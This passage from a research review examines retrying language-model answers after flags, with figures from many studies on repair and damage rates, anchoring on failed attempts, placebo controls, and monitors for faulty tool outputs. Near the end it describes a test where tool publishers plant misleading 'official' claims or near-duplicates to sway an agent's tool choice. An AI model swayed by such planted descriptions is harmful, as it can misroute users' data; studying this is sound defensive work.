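*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) illustrates this with Huang and colleagues' published results for GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics questions. GPT-4 got 191 right at first. When it reviewed all its answers without outside feedback, the total fell to 183. When the procedure used the reference answers to leave right answers alone, the total rose to 195. The second procedure could not damage right answers, so the gain must have come from exactly four repairs. The totals for the first procedure fit anything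 from no repairs and 8 damaged answers to 9 repairs and 17 damaged answers.

An experiment on known failures is a fair guide to deployment if the deployed check never flags a right answer, as in Rykhtik's programming loop, where every rejected answer was wrong. Such an experiment is also a reasonable way to compare repair rates. On 1,068 failed training questions, Hegde's diagnosis-based retry repaired 18.5% and a version without the diagnosis repaired 15.1%. But a developer can't learn from this comparison which version would damage fewer right answers.

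A small change to a retry can greatly affect how often it breaks working code. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 short Python programs that had passed their tests. The revisions broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material another model had written as help. Retrying only failed programs would not have revealed this damage.

### When imprecise flags still pay

Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured damage directly in a recent group of models. Their agents answered questions about UniProt, a protein database organised as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. An agent writes a SPARQL query, runs it and reports the result. The check compares the query with an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of entity in the graph and the links allowed between them. If the ontology states that only people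 have birth dates and that no city is a person, the check will flag a query for a city's birth date. It will also flag a correct query for a city's population if that property was left out of the ontology by mistake.

The seven models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B. Each attempted 210 test questions three times, and 3,383 of the answers contained a query the program could check. After a flag, the agent continued the same conversation and still had its tools. The program told it that its earlier answer no longer counted and asked for a final one. A specific message identified the broken rule and the part of the query that broke it, while a generic message only asked the agent to check its answer again.

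The ontology published with UniProt was poor at detecting wrong answers. Only 17.1% of its flags fell on wrong answers, compared with 15.5% of random flags, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to 6.3 points. Yet one retry with the specific message fixed 28 answers and damaged only 5. Because the damage rate was only about 1%, retries would break even if about 3.5% of flags fell on wrong answers. Even random flags would have fixed more answers than they damaged if they had led to the same repair and damage rates.

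The agents' own models also served as judges, reading the question, the query, the results and the answer. Their flags were much more precise, at 31.3%. But when the agents retried with the judge's reasons, they fixed 40 answers and damaged 83, so the system got worse despite the higher precision. The published figures imply a damage rate of about 18% and a break-even precision near 49%.

The judge and the ontology flagged different answers and gave the agents different messages, so the experiment can't show whether the damage came from the choice of answers, the messages, or both. Agents may be more likely to accept a plausible but mistaken criticism than a message that an answer breaks an ontology rule. The judge may also flag right answers that the agents were more likely to change anyway.

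In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), imprecise flags were also worth a retry because retries rarely turned right answers into wrong ones. Four open-weight models looked for errors in 1,920 solutions by the model Nemotron-3-super to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. They flagged 877 solutions, of which 505 had the right answer. Nemotron then attempted each flagged problem again with its first solution and the four models' comments in the prompt.

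| Check | Flag precision | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even precision | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace detector (Hegde) | 87.6% | 12.3% | 74.6% | 85.9% | 58 | 50 |
| Published ontology (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 17.1% | 28.3% | 1.0% | about 3.5% | 28 | 5 |
| Judge model (Orzechowski and colleagues) | 31.3% | about 19% | about 18% | about 49% | 40 | 83 |
| Jury of four models (Wang and colleagues) | 42.4% | 48.7% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 181 | 18 |

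Retrying the solutions that the jury flagged raised accuracy on all 1,920 solutions from 80.0% to 88.5%. When Wang and colleagues counted only retries for errors that the jury had labelled fatal, the number of retries fell from 877 to 338, but accuracy reached only 85.3%. Flags needed a precision of only about 7% for retries to break even, so being more selective mostly meant missing repairs. Wang and colleagues did not compare these retries with a blind resample, so part of the gain may come from simply trying again. Part may also come from the jury's own mathematics, because some of its comments contained the correct value.

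On UniProt, the repair rate also differed between detectors, whereas Hegde assumes it stays the same. An ontology that Orzechowski and colleagues derived from the data had a precision of 29.9%, well above the published ontology's. But retries repaired 7.0% of the wrong answers it flagged, compared with 28.3% for the published ontology. In total, 3 answers were repaired and 1 was damaged. A more precise detector can therefore flag errors that are harder to repair, although the messages also differed here.

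Models corrected more of their wrong answers after the specific message than after the generic one (28.3% against 20.2%), but they also changed more of their right answers to wrong ones (1.0% against 0.2%). In Orzechowski and colleagues' preregistered comparison, which weights each model equally, the specific message led to 0.2 more right answers per 100 flags than the generic one (95% interval −3.2 to 3.1). The study had little power to detect a difference this small, so it does not establish which message is better.

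Retrying answers flagged by the published ontology changed accuracy only slightly for every model, from a loss of 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder to a gain of 1.0 for Gemma and DeepSeek. Nearly 580 retries produced a net gain of 23 correct answers, or one for every 25 retries, and a typical retry used about 66,000 tokens. The benefit also didn't carry over reliably to other data. When the prompt included the data-derived ontology, retrying after the published ontology's flags raised Qwen3.8's accuracy by 1.6 points on UniProt but lowered it by 3.8 on a company's knowledge graph.

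### Retrying everything or only the uncertain cases

A system that retries every answer has a flag precision equal to the model's error rate. As the model improves, that precision falls, so the retry has to be less likely to turn a right answer wrong. Reitich calculates that for a model with 75% accuracy, retrying everything helps only if the repair rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) is more than 3 times the damage rate (the share of right answers made wrong). At 95% accuracy, it must be more than 19 times as high, so a damage rate above 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the retry repairs every error.

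Zhang asked 29 open-weight models to reconsider their answers without any new evidence. Two Llama models each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers, on different tasks. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B also changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so few right answers that its accuracy still rose by 25.5 points. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, but because it had started with 89% right, it corrected 122 answers, spoiled 159 and lost accuracy. Always revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on the same reading questions.

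A flag needs to be compared with both never retrying and always retrying. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, a learned rule for choosing when to revise raised accuracy from 17.4% to 43.6%, but revising everything raised it to 43.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a learned rule raised it to 86.0%. On a test of causal reasoning, the rule for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B left accuracy at 56.1%, while revising everything would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang treats the results for these rules as exploratory because the saved records don't establish that every rule was tested on fresh examples.

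A flag can also be useful just for saving computation. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) tested DeepSeek-v3.2 on the 12,032 ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro. The program flagged an answer if the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer letters was above 0.8 or the highest probability was below 0.6. This flagged 7,347 answers (61%), of which 57% were wrong. The second attempt corrected 2,912 wrong answers and changed 107 right answers to wrong ones.

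Retrying only the flagged questions raised accuracy from 60.72% to 84.03%. Retrying every question raised it to 84.35%, so limiting retries to flagged questions avoided 39% of them and lost only 0.3 points. The flagged questions had a repair rate of 69% and a damage rate of 3.4%. Of the unflagged questions, 11% were wrong. If the same rates had applied to them, retrying them would have added about 210 correct answers, but it added only about 38. The fixed-rate assumption therefore fails here as well, and in this case the uncertainty score helped find the errors that a second attempt could repair.

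The size of the overall gain is harder to interpret because the second attempt used a different prompt. That prompt included the whole first output, a notice that the model had been uncertain, and an instruction to discard the old answer and work the problem out again from first principles. Both prompts asked for working and had the same 4,000-token limit, but only the second asked for more careful reasoning and gave the model an earlier attempt to draw on.

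The first attempt seems to have been unusually poor. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 14.4% on history and 16.3% on law, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. After the retries, it scored 74.5% and 66.3%. For reference, Sun cites a history score of 70.1% for GPT-4o, a much older model. The first prompt may have drawn out too little reasoning, or the program may have misread some of the answers. In either case, much of the gain could come from correcting a weak first attempt, and a better first prompt might have achieved it without a retry.

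Sun tried to rule this out by giving the retry instruction in a single pass, without a previous answer. Accuracy fell below the original 60.72%, though the paper doesn't give the new figure. Sun takes this as evidence that the gain depends on having a real first attempt to reconsider. But Sun was instructing the model to discard an answer it had never given, which may itself have lowered accuracy. An ordinary request to reason carefully would have been a fairer control.

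The same method brought much smaller gains on other models. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-v3.2 rose from 76.0% to 78.7% with 21% of questions asked again, and Qwen3-235B rose from 81.4% to 82.6% with 65% asked again. On the easier MMLU questions, accuracy went from 91.13% to 91.18%. For a model that already reasons well on its first attempt, a gain of up to about three points is therefore more realistic.

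### Keeping the first answer unless the new one is safer

Most of the experiments so far used the "replace" rule, under which every damaged answer reaches the user. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) tested GuardedRepair, a strict version of the more cautious rule, which keeps the first answer by default.

The first answers came from deepseek-v4-flash, which solved 95.6% of 1,319 school mathematics questions and got 58 wrong. Fixed rules flagged 508 of these answers, but only 43 of those were wrong, a precision of 8.5%. A stronger model, deepseek-v4-pro, then wrote up to three new solutions for each flagged question. The program accepted the first new solution that was cleanly formatted, raised no serious warning that a number was attached to the wrong thing, and had a calculation that led to the final answer. If none met these conditions,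 it kept the original.

| Policy | Calls to the stronger model | Repaired | Damaged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve every question again | 1,319 | 13 | 47 | 93.03% |
| Solve flagged questions again | 508 | 13 | 7 | 96.06% |
| Up to three new solutions with guards, without showing the first attempt | 1,498 | 12 | 3 | 96.29% |
| GuardedRepair | 1,498 | 17 | 0 | 96.89% |

Flagging had a precision of only 8.5%, but it cut the number of damaged answers from 47 to 7 without losing any repairs. The guards reduced the damage further. In one question about interest, they kept the correct original answer of 803 and rejected a new answer of 760.42 that came from a different interpretation of the interest. But they also rejected good repairs in 8 of the 25 cases where the original answer was wrong and the stronger model produced at least one correct solution. In one of these, a question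 about a daily calorie deficit, the new answer of 525 was correct, but the program kept the original 31 because of a leftover warning about the quantities.

The main run damaged no answers, but this was partly luck. In three reruns from the same first answers, Xia found 19, 13 and 12 repairs and 0, 1 and 2 damaged answers. On another collection of word problems, with first answers from the much weaker qwen2.5:1.5b, four samples of 1,000 questions had between 87 and 104 repairs and up to 6 damaged answers. The guards kept damage low in every run, but when the first model is already accurate, each repair takes many calls to the stronger model. The main run made 1,498 of these calls for 17 repairs, or about 88 per repair.

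## What the second attempt is shown

The prompt for an informed retry can say only that the first attempt failed, or it can include a written diagnosis or general guidance on the task. Most experiments comparing these additions with a blind resample retry only answers known to be wrong, so they measure how often a retry repairs a wrong answer but not how often it damages a correct one.

### Early doubts about self-correction

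In Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, GPT-4's score fell after it reviewed its own answers. This result became standard evidence that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Programming looked more promising because running a program supplies that feedback. Early repair systems added the failed program and its error to the prompt and scored higher than a single attempt.

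Olausson and colleagues (2024) questioned that comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, because a repair loop also gets more attempts. Repair often did no better than independent sampling with the same budget. As Arimbur (2026) recounts in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, GPT-4 gained substantially from repair, while GPT-3.5 often gained nothing or got worse.

Research on written self-reflection has the same problem. In *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024), a condition called Retry, which gave the models almost no added information, significantly raised exam scores for every model. The paper suggests that the models either took more care the second time or moved to their second most likely answer. More informative reflections raised scores further, but some of them hinted at the right answer. On an open-ended task in *Illusions of reflection* (2025), results from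 a plain retry did not differ significantly from those of two richer reflection prompts. Prompts with an explanation produced the largest average gain, but their advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

### A placebo for the retry

To measure what feedback adds, an experiment needs a control that gets the same number of attempts without the feedback. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, built one for Python programming, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and the 378 short tasks of MBPP+. Each model wrote one program per task with greedy decoding. If the program failed, the model had up to eight retries at a temperature of 0.8, under one of four conditions:

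- a blind resample;
- a placebo, which showed the failed program with a notice that it was incorrect;
- feedback, which showed the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned;
- reflection, which added to the feedback an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting.

The table shows the share of all tasks solved by the end, with the output tokens used in brackets.

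| Model | First attempt | Blind resample | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

The 1.5B model failed 164 tasks on its first attempt. Blind resampling repaired about 42% of them within eight retries, compared with about 28% for each of the other prompts. For the 3B model, resampling repaired 45% and the placebo 28%. Resampling's lead over the placebo is statistically significant for both models. At 7B, none of the informed prompts differed significantly from resampling. Reflection ended 0.8 points ahead of resampling but used two and a half times as many tokens.

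Feedback scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than the placebo at the three model sizes, and none of these differences was significant. This is surprising because the feedback quoted failing cases from the same tests that Verma used for scoring. The choice of control also changes the conclusion. Feedback raised the 1.5B model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but lowered it by 6.1 points compared with blind resampling.

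Verma attributes the loss to anchoring: a model that sees its failed program makes small edits to it instead of looking for another approach. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries produced a near-identical program, compared with 2% to 14% of blind resamples. Reflection cut these near-copies by roughly a third and was the best of the three informed prompts at 3B and 7B.

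A long prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant change in accuracy. The control is inexact because the programs were added before first attempts rather than retries, but the result makes prompt length a less likely explanation.

DeepSeek-Coder, a second model family, also did worse when shown the failed program, by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across six configurations, including one Qwen model at two levels of numerical precision, the loss shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better, because the model has a better program to edit.

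Part of that correlation arises, though, because a weaker model fails more tasks, so the same drop in its repair rate lowers its overall score by more points. As a share of the tasks each model had failed, the loss was 14% to 18% in the four weaker configurations, about 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and about 7% for Qwen 7B. By this measure, the loss from anchoring still seems smaller for the two strongest models, but the trend among the four weaker configurations mostly disappears.

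*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) further separated the effects of what the retry prompt includes, using harder cases and even smaller models. It tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 task-model pairs in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Each condition allowed four new attempts. Blind resampling solved 26 of the 290 pairs, while showing only the failed code solved 8. Adding generic bullet points to the code raised the total to 11, and adding facts from running the code raised it to 26. The facts made up for the harm of showing the code, but the two together did no better than blind resampling, which included neither.

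İşcan also tested the instruction about the failure separately from the failed code. The instruction changed the number of solved cases by only three ($p = 0.36$), so most of the harm seems to come from the code or from the length it adds to the prompt.

Verma and İşcan disagree about whether test results help once the model can see its failed program. İşcan's evidence that they help is fragile. The advantage of real facts over generic text reversed in a small separate sample, and in later experiments an execution trace did no better than a placebo in the same format. In both studies, no prompt with information about the failed attempt significantly beat blind resampling.

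### Copying from the context

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured anchoring at the token level. The experiment used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, mostly as agents that call tools. Agent software normally records each call and the tool's reply, so after a failure the prompt contains both the failed call and the error message.

Let $a$ be the failed call. Gumaan compared the probability that the model writes $a$ before the failure with the probability that it writes $a$ again afterwards, and split the change into two parts:

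$$\log \frac{P(a \mid \text{call and error in context})}{P(a \mid \text{neither in context})}=\Delta_{\text{copy}}+\Delta_{\text{sem}}.$$

The first part, $\Delta_{\text{copy}}$, is the change when the context includes the call and a neutral reply that doesn't indicate whether the call worked. The second, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$, is the further change when an error message replaces the neutral reply. If error messages worked as developers intend, $\Delta_{\text{sem}}$ would be negative and large enough to outweigh any copying.

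Every model became more likely to repeat a failed call after being shown the call and its error message. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. The error message made repetition slightly more likely for tool calls and slightly less likely for program repair. The copying effect was weaker in the larger models.

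Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong reduced the effect by 76%. A developer can therefore describe the error and leave out the call itself, which the model tends to copy.

Deleting the whole failed attempt also removes that text, which makes the retry a blind resample. But Gumaan's agents used greedy decoding, so the original prompt produced the original mistake again. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, and task success didn't change. Verma's blind resamples avoided this because they used a temperature of 0.8.

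The evidence from longer agent tasks is weaker. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, estimates that a failed attempt left in the context multiplies the error rate of each later step by 7.1. The estimate rests on two published scores for one coding agent, which solved 76.1% of a set of software issues in one attempt and 81.2% in three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts with the same chance of success on every issue would have solved 98.6%. In Yang's model, the whole gap comes from the failed attempts left in the context.

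Variation in difficulty could explain the gap just as well, because the issues left after a first failure tend to be harder. In Yang's comparison, another agent made five attempts at each issue, carrying nothing over from one to the next. If the attempts were independent, it would have been expected to solve 86.7% of the issues, but it solved 49.5%. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) tested a fresh context directly in a small experiment. The agents failed in different ways, but successes fell from one in 20 attempts to none.

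### Guidance without the failed program

*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) found a large benefit from informed retries. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote Python programs that controlled a simulated robot arm to lift a cube or stack one cube on another. After a failure, a set of rules assigned the failure one of 14 labels, and a lookup table supplied a short piece of advice. For example, if the robot had lifted the cube and then dropped it, the advice was not to open the gripper after lifting. The simulator then reset, and the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one.

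Aphale and Singh started each method from the same 252 failed programs and allowed up to five retries.

| What the retry prompt adds | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resample) | 68.3% |
| Advice for the failure that occurred | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different failure on the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed piece of advice for each task | 86.1% |
| Rules already in the prompt, repeated | 61.1% |
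| The failed program and matching advice, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

Advice matched to the failure had a repair rate 17 points higher than resampling (95% interval 9.9 to 24.2). But advice for the wrong failure worked about as well, as did fixed advice that ignored the failure. The intervals for these two comparisons extend to about six points in either direction, so matching might still help a little. Most of the benefit seems to come from general guidance on the task.

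If so, the guidance should also help before anything has failed. When Aphale and Singh included the fixed advice from the first attempt on 700 new scenes, first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. After six attempts, this method had solved 92.4% of the scenes, compared with 89.6% when matching advice came only after a failure and 73.1% with blind resampling. It also used the fewest tokens per solved scene. The difference between 92.4% and 89.6% isn't statistically significant, and the new first prompt also changed the general instructions. Still, the result supports the suspicion, raised by Sun's experiment with DeepSeek-v3.2, that some gains from a retry come from a better prompt.

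Extra text can also lower the repair rate. Repeating rules that were already in the prompt repaired fewer failures than adding nothing. In an earlier round, generic instructions of the same length as the advice lowered the repair rate by 29.8 points compared with resampling, although the prompts in that round also referred to a "repair plan" that didn't always exist. In another early test, asking the model to write its own critique and then showing it the critique without the old program repaired 56.0% of failures, compared with 70.6% for resampling.

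Advice can also be wrong for the task. To place a nut, the robot had to grasp its rim, but the advice for a failed grasp was to hold the object at its centre. Blind resampling repaired 39 of 40 failures on this task, while retrying with the advice repaired 33. Developers who reuse advice across tasks should check for such conflicts.

These results are compatible with Verma's because the prompts differed. Every informed retry in Verma's experiment included the failed program, while Aphale and Singh's successful prompts left it out. When Aphale and Singh included the program and asked for an edit, the repair rate fell far below that of resampling. Anchoring may not explain the whole drop, since the request to edit may itself have discouraged larger changes.

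The information shown to the model also differed between the Python and robot tasks. A failing test gives one input for which a Python function returns the wrong value, and the model still has to work out why. The advice for a robot task describes a step that programs for that task often miss, so it remains useful even if the next program takes a different approach.

Showing the old program may have done so much more harm on the robot tasks because the first attempts were worse. Verma's 7B model, from the same Qwen2.5-Coder family, got 70.9% of its first programs right and lost little from being shown its failed ones. On the robot tasks, only about 19% of first programs worked. A failed robot program was probably further from a working one, which made it a worse starting point for an edit.

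Guidance also adds less when resampling already works well. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed 55 of its first attempts at stacking cubes. Blind resampling and matching advice both repaired the same 52.

### When the notice gives the answer away

A retry prompt can add as little as a statement that the last answer was wrong. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) tested this on eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, as a baseline for a method in which the model received the correct answer, wrote itself a hint that didn't reveal it, and tried the question again with the hint. The hints raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points, and the statement alone raised it by 2.45.

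The mean gain with the notice was about 3.7 points on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, but only about 0.9 points on two collections of mathematics problems that require a numerical answer. The largest gain was 13.9 points, for Gemma-2-2B on five-option logic questions from a law school admission test.

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan point out that the notice narrows the choice of answers. If a model has answered "yes" and learns that this is wrong, the answer must be "no". With $m$ options, a model that picks at random among those it hasn't tried will repair a wrong answer with probability

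$$R=\frac{1}{m-1},$$

which is 100% for yes-or-no questions and 33% for four options. The model needs no better understanding of the question to achieve this.

In deployment, a flag can be wrong, and then the same behaviour does damage. A model that always abandons its first answer after a notice has a damage rate of 100%. The break-even precision is therefore

$$\frac{D}{R+D}=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{m-1}+1}=\frac{m-1}{m},$$

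or 50% for yes-or-no questions and 75% for four options. A model that chooses better than at random among the remaining options could tolerate a less precise check. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan sent the notice only after wrong answers, so this damage could not appear in their results.

But models don't always rule out the rejected option. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that models often kept choosing the same one or two answers over many rounds, even after being told repeatedly that those answers were wrong.

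### Detailed feedback for larger models

Jiang and colleagues tested how much Llama 3.3, two Llama 4 models and two versions of Claude 3.7 could improve with nearly perfect feedback on nine sets of questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini compared the attempt with the correct answer, and with a full solution if one was available, then wrote feedback on the mistake. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt.

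For the Llama models, a detailed explanation worked much better than a bare notice. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points higher than with the notice "The answer is wrong!" On GPQA, the gain was 10.6 points. Unlike the advice in the robot experiment, these explanations drew on the correct answer to each question, so they could contain much more information about it.

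But every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached if it had made full use of the feedback. Most improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME, even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below their targets. Another model, o4-mini, classified the two Claude models' remaining errors and attributed 63% to 100% of them, depending on the question set, to a failure to follow clear and accurate feedback. Its labels matched those of human annotators in 96% of the cases they checked.

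Jiang and colleagues call this feedback friction. They found that it wasn't explained by the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Raising the temperature in each round helped little. They got better results by drawing 25 answers, discarding any the model had already tried and choosing one of the rest at random, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The gain from discarding repeats suggests that the models' tendency to repeat earlier answers is part of the problem. The main experiments had no blind resample for comparison, so they can't show how much better the models would have done without their failed attempts in the prompt.

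User feedback can also supply information that a model wouldn't find alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large and a small model revised flawed responses, some with artificial faults and some from natural conversations. On the natural ones, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The models saw the flawed response even without feedback, so the difference measures the effect of the user's comment rather than of another attempt.

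For code, a comparison of repair with independent resampling suggests that repair becomes more advantageous as models become more capable. Arimbur gave seven models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four retries, each with the previous program and its error message. Accuracy rose by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of Python tasks and by 16.0 to 30.0 on another.

Retries fixed about 77% of name errors, where the message identifies an undefined variable or function, but about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong result. An error message is most useful when it also identifies the change to make. Asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step before fixing the code increased its gain from repair by up to 5.5 points. Some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement may be superficial, because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from extracting its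 first program correctly.

Verma's and İşcan's placebo-controlled tests only used models with up to 7 billion parameters, so they don't establish how much anchoring affects 2026 frontier models. Among the newer models in Orzechowski and colleagues' database experiment, specific ontology messages had no clear advantage over generic ones. For a current model, the safest approach is to compare an informed retry with a blind resample on the same failures before paying for the longer prompt.

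### Giving an agent another option

An agent can retry a single step in the middle of a task, and the retry may need a different tool. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies this for quiet faults, where a tool returns a wrong value in the expected format. Its monitor learns rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive or that the returned order number matches the one requested. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a note that identifies the problem and lists other tools the agent could use.

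DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max each attempted 80 difficult tasks, with one fault in every task. The monitor raised the number of completed tasks from 35 to 90 out of 320. It rescued 62 runs that had failed without it, but 7 runs that had succeeded without it failed when it was used. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 tasks with the monitor, up from 5 without it.

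The list of tools seems to account for most of the gain. When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed it from the note, the agents did no better than without a note, and restoring it added 11.4 points. A specific description of the fault had no detectable advantage over a general warning, although a difference smaller than about 18 points could have gone unnoticed. After a note, the agents switched to a listed tool in 48.6% of cases and called the same tool again in 14.0%.

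This fits the robot results, where general guidance worked as well as advice matched to the failure. In both experiments, the useful addition described what to do next. The agents' original instructions already told them to inspect unexpected results, so another reminder to be careful added little.

The monitor helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent. On a set of retail tasks, it raised completions by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 41 to 55 out of 100, and all of that net gain came from faults in an order's status. On another set, the agent completed 25 of 32 tasks despite the faults, and the monitor didn't change that total. On 114 runs with no fault, the agents completed 74 tasks with or without the monitor, but five runs that failed without it succeeded with it, and five did the reverse. The monitor detected only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents, because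 many of them were in plausible text that none of its rules covered.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) compared several ways of retrying the choice of tool. Llama-3.1 8B chose from a list of ten tools that other publishers could influence. In one test, some tools' descriptions made misleading claims of authority, such as "official". In the other, near-duplicates could crowd the right tool out of the list. The figures are upper confidence bounds on the probability of a satisfactory choice, so the observed success rates were slightly lower.

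| Retry | Misleading tools | Near-duplicate tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| One, with no memory of the first choice | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One, with the first tool removed | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Two, with the result of each failed call added | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Removing the failed tool raised the bound by about six points over a plain retry. Removing the tool, like discarding repeated answers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, prevents the same mistake without relying on the model to avoid it. The last row has the highest bounds, but it combines an extra retry with extra information, so the table doesn't show which of the two helped.

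Yeon and colleagues count a retry as a recovery only if no unsafe action has happened first. An agent that picks the wrong search tool can search again, but if it has sent a password to the wrong service, a retry can't undo that. Even a rollback can restore only what the system controls, so actions of this kind have to be checked before the tool runs.

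## How recovery fell with task depth in one coding experiment

A repair rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold on harder ones. *Playing Psychic* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by chaining one, two or three short programs into a single task and retrying some of the failures at each length. On one collection, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, repaired 80% of its flagged failures on single functions but only 15% on chains of three. Fang and colleagues conclude that failures on longer chains reflect deeper breakdowns in reasoning, which a simple retry can't fix. The counts show a large drop between one program and two, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

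### Chaining programs to set the depth

The tasks came from three collections. In CRUXEval, the model reads a Python function and predicts its output for a given input. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the functions are 3 to 13 lines long and simple enough for an undergraduate-level programmer to work out in their head. In SAFIM, the model fills in a missing block of a program, and in CodeLingua it translates a program into another language.

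Level 1 (L1) tasks are the original tasks. For level 2 (L2), Fang and colleagues join two programs where the second can take the first one's output as its input. For level 3 (L3), they join three. For CRUXEval, running the joined programs gives the correct answer, so the method can produce new tasks without anyone writing solutions.

For example, one function returns "space" if a text contains only spaces and "no" otherwise. Another replaces each letter from a to d with the next letter of the alphabet, then counts how often each letter occurs. Given a single space, the first function returns "space", and the second turns that into [1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

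The number of programs is only a rough measure of difficulty. The first function here has two possible outputs, so the whole chain does too. In another chain in the paper, the last function returns "no" for any text that contains a letter. A model could make a mistake in the first step and still give the right answer.

### From a reasoning trace to a flag

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model, attempted every task. Fang and colleagues then turned each reasoning trace into what they call a thought-tree:

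1. They split the trace into segments, using sentence length, code boundaries and words such as "wait" and "alternatively".
2. A language model gave each segment one of seven labels, including code analysis, bug fixing and mental execution (working through the program with actual values).
3. A language model attached each segment to an earlier one as a continuation, a contrast or a rephrasing.

The researchers measured the tree's depth, size and branching, along with the trace's length, the variety of its vocabulary, signs of backtracking and the share of each label. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the L1 traces to predict whether an answer was right.

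Long, fragmented traces were more often wrong, and traces with a more varied vocabulary were more often right. Other signs depended on the task. Statements about the code were associated with right answers on CRUXEval, but frequent code analysis was associated with failure on CodeLingua.

The classifier was often less accurate than a rule that always made the same prediction. On R1's CRUXEval traces, its accuracy was 88%, 75% and 73% at the three levels. Always predicting "right" would have scored about 94%, 79% and 79%, the share of answers R1 got right. For QwQ on SAFIM, the classifier scored 79% at L1, compared with 51% for always predicting "wrong", but only 71% at L3, where always predicting "wrong" would have scored 91%. A classifier can fall below this baseline and still produce useful flags, but the paper doesn't report how precise those flags would be on answers of unknown correctness.

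It is also unclear whether the classifier chose the answers to retry. The caption of the results table credits the classifier, but the main text describes a different rule, based on the z-score

$$z=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the value of a feature in one trace, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature among right traces. The program flagged a trace if $z$ was above 1.96 for at least one of the main predictive features. Fang and colleagues don't specify whether the right traces came from the same level. This matters because a trace about three functions is naturally longer than a trace about one, so a threshold from L1 could flag ordinary L3 traces.

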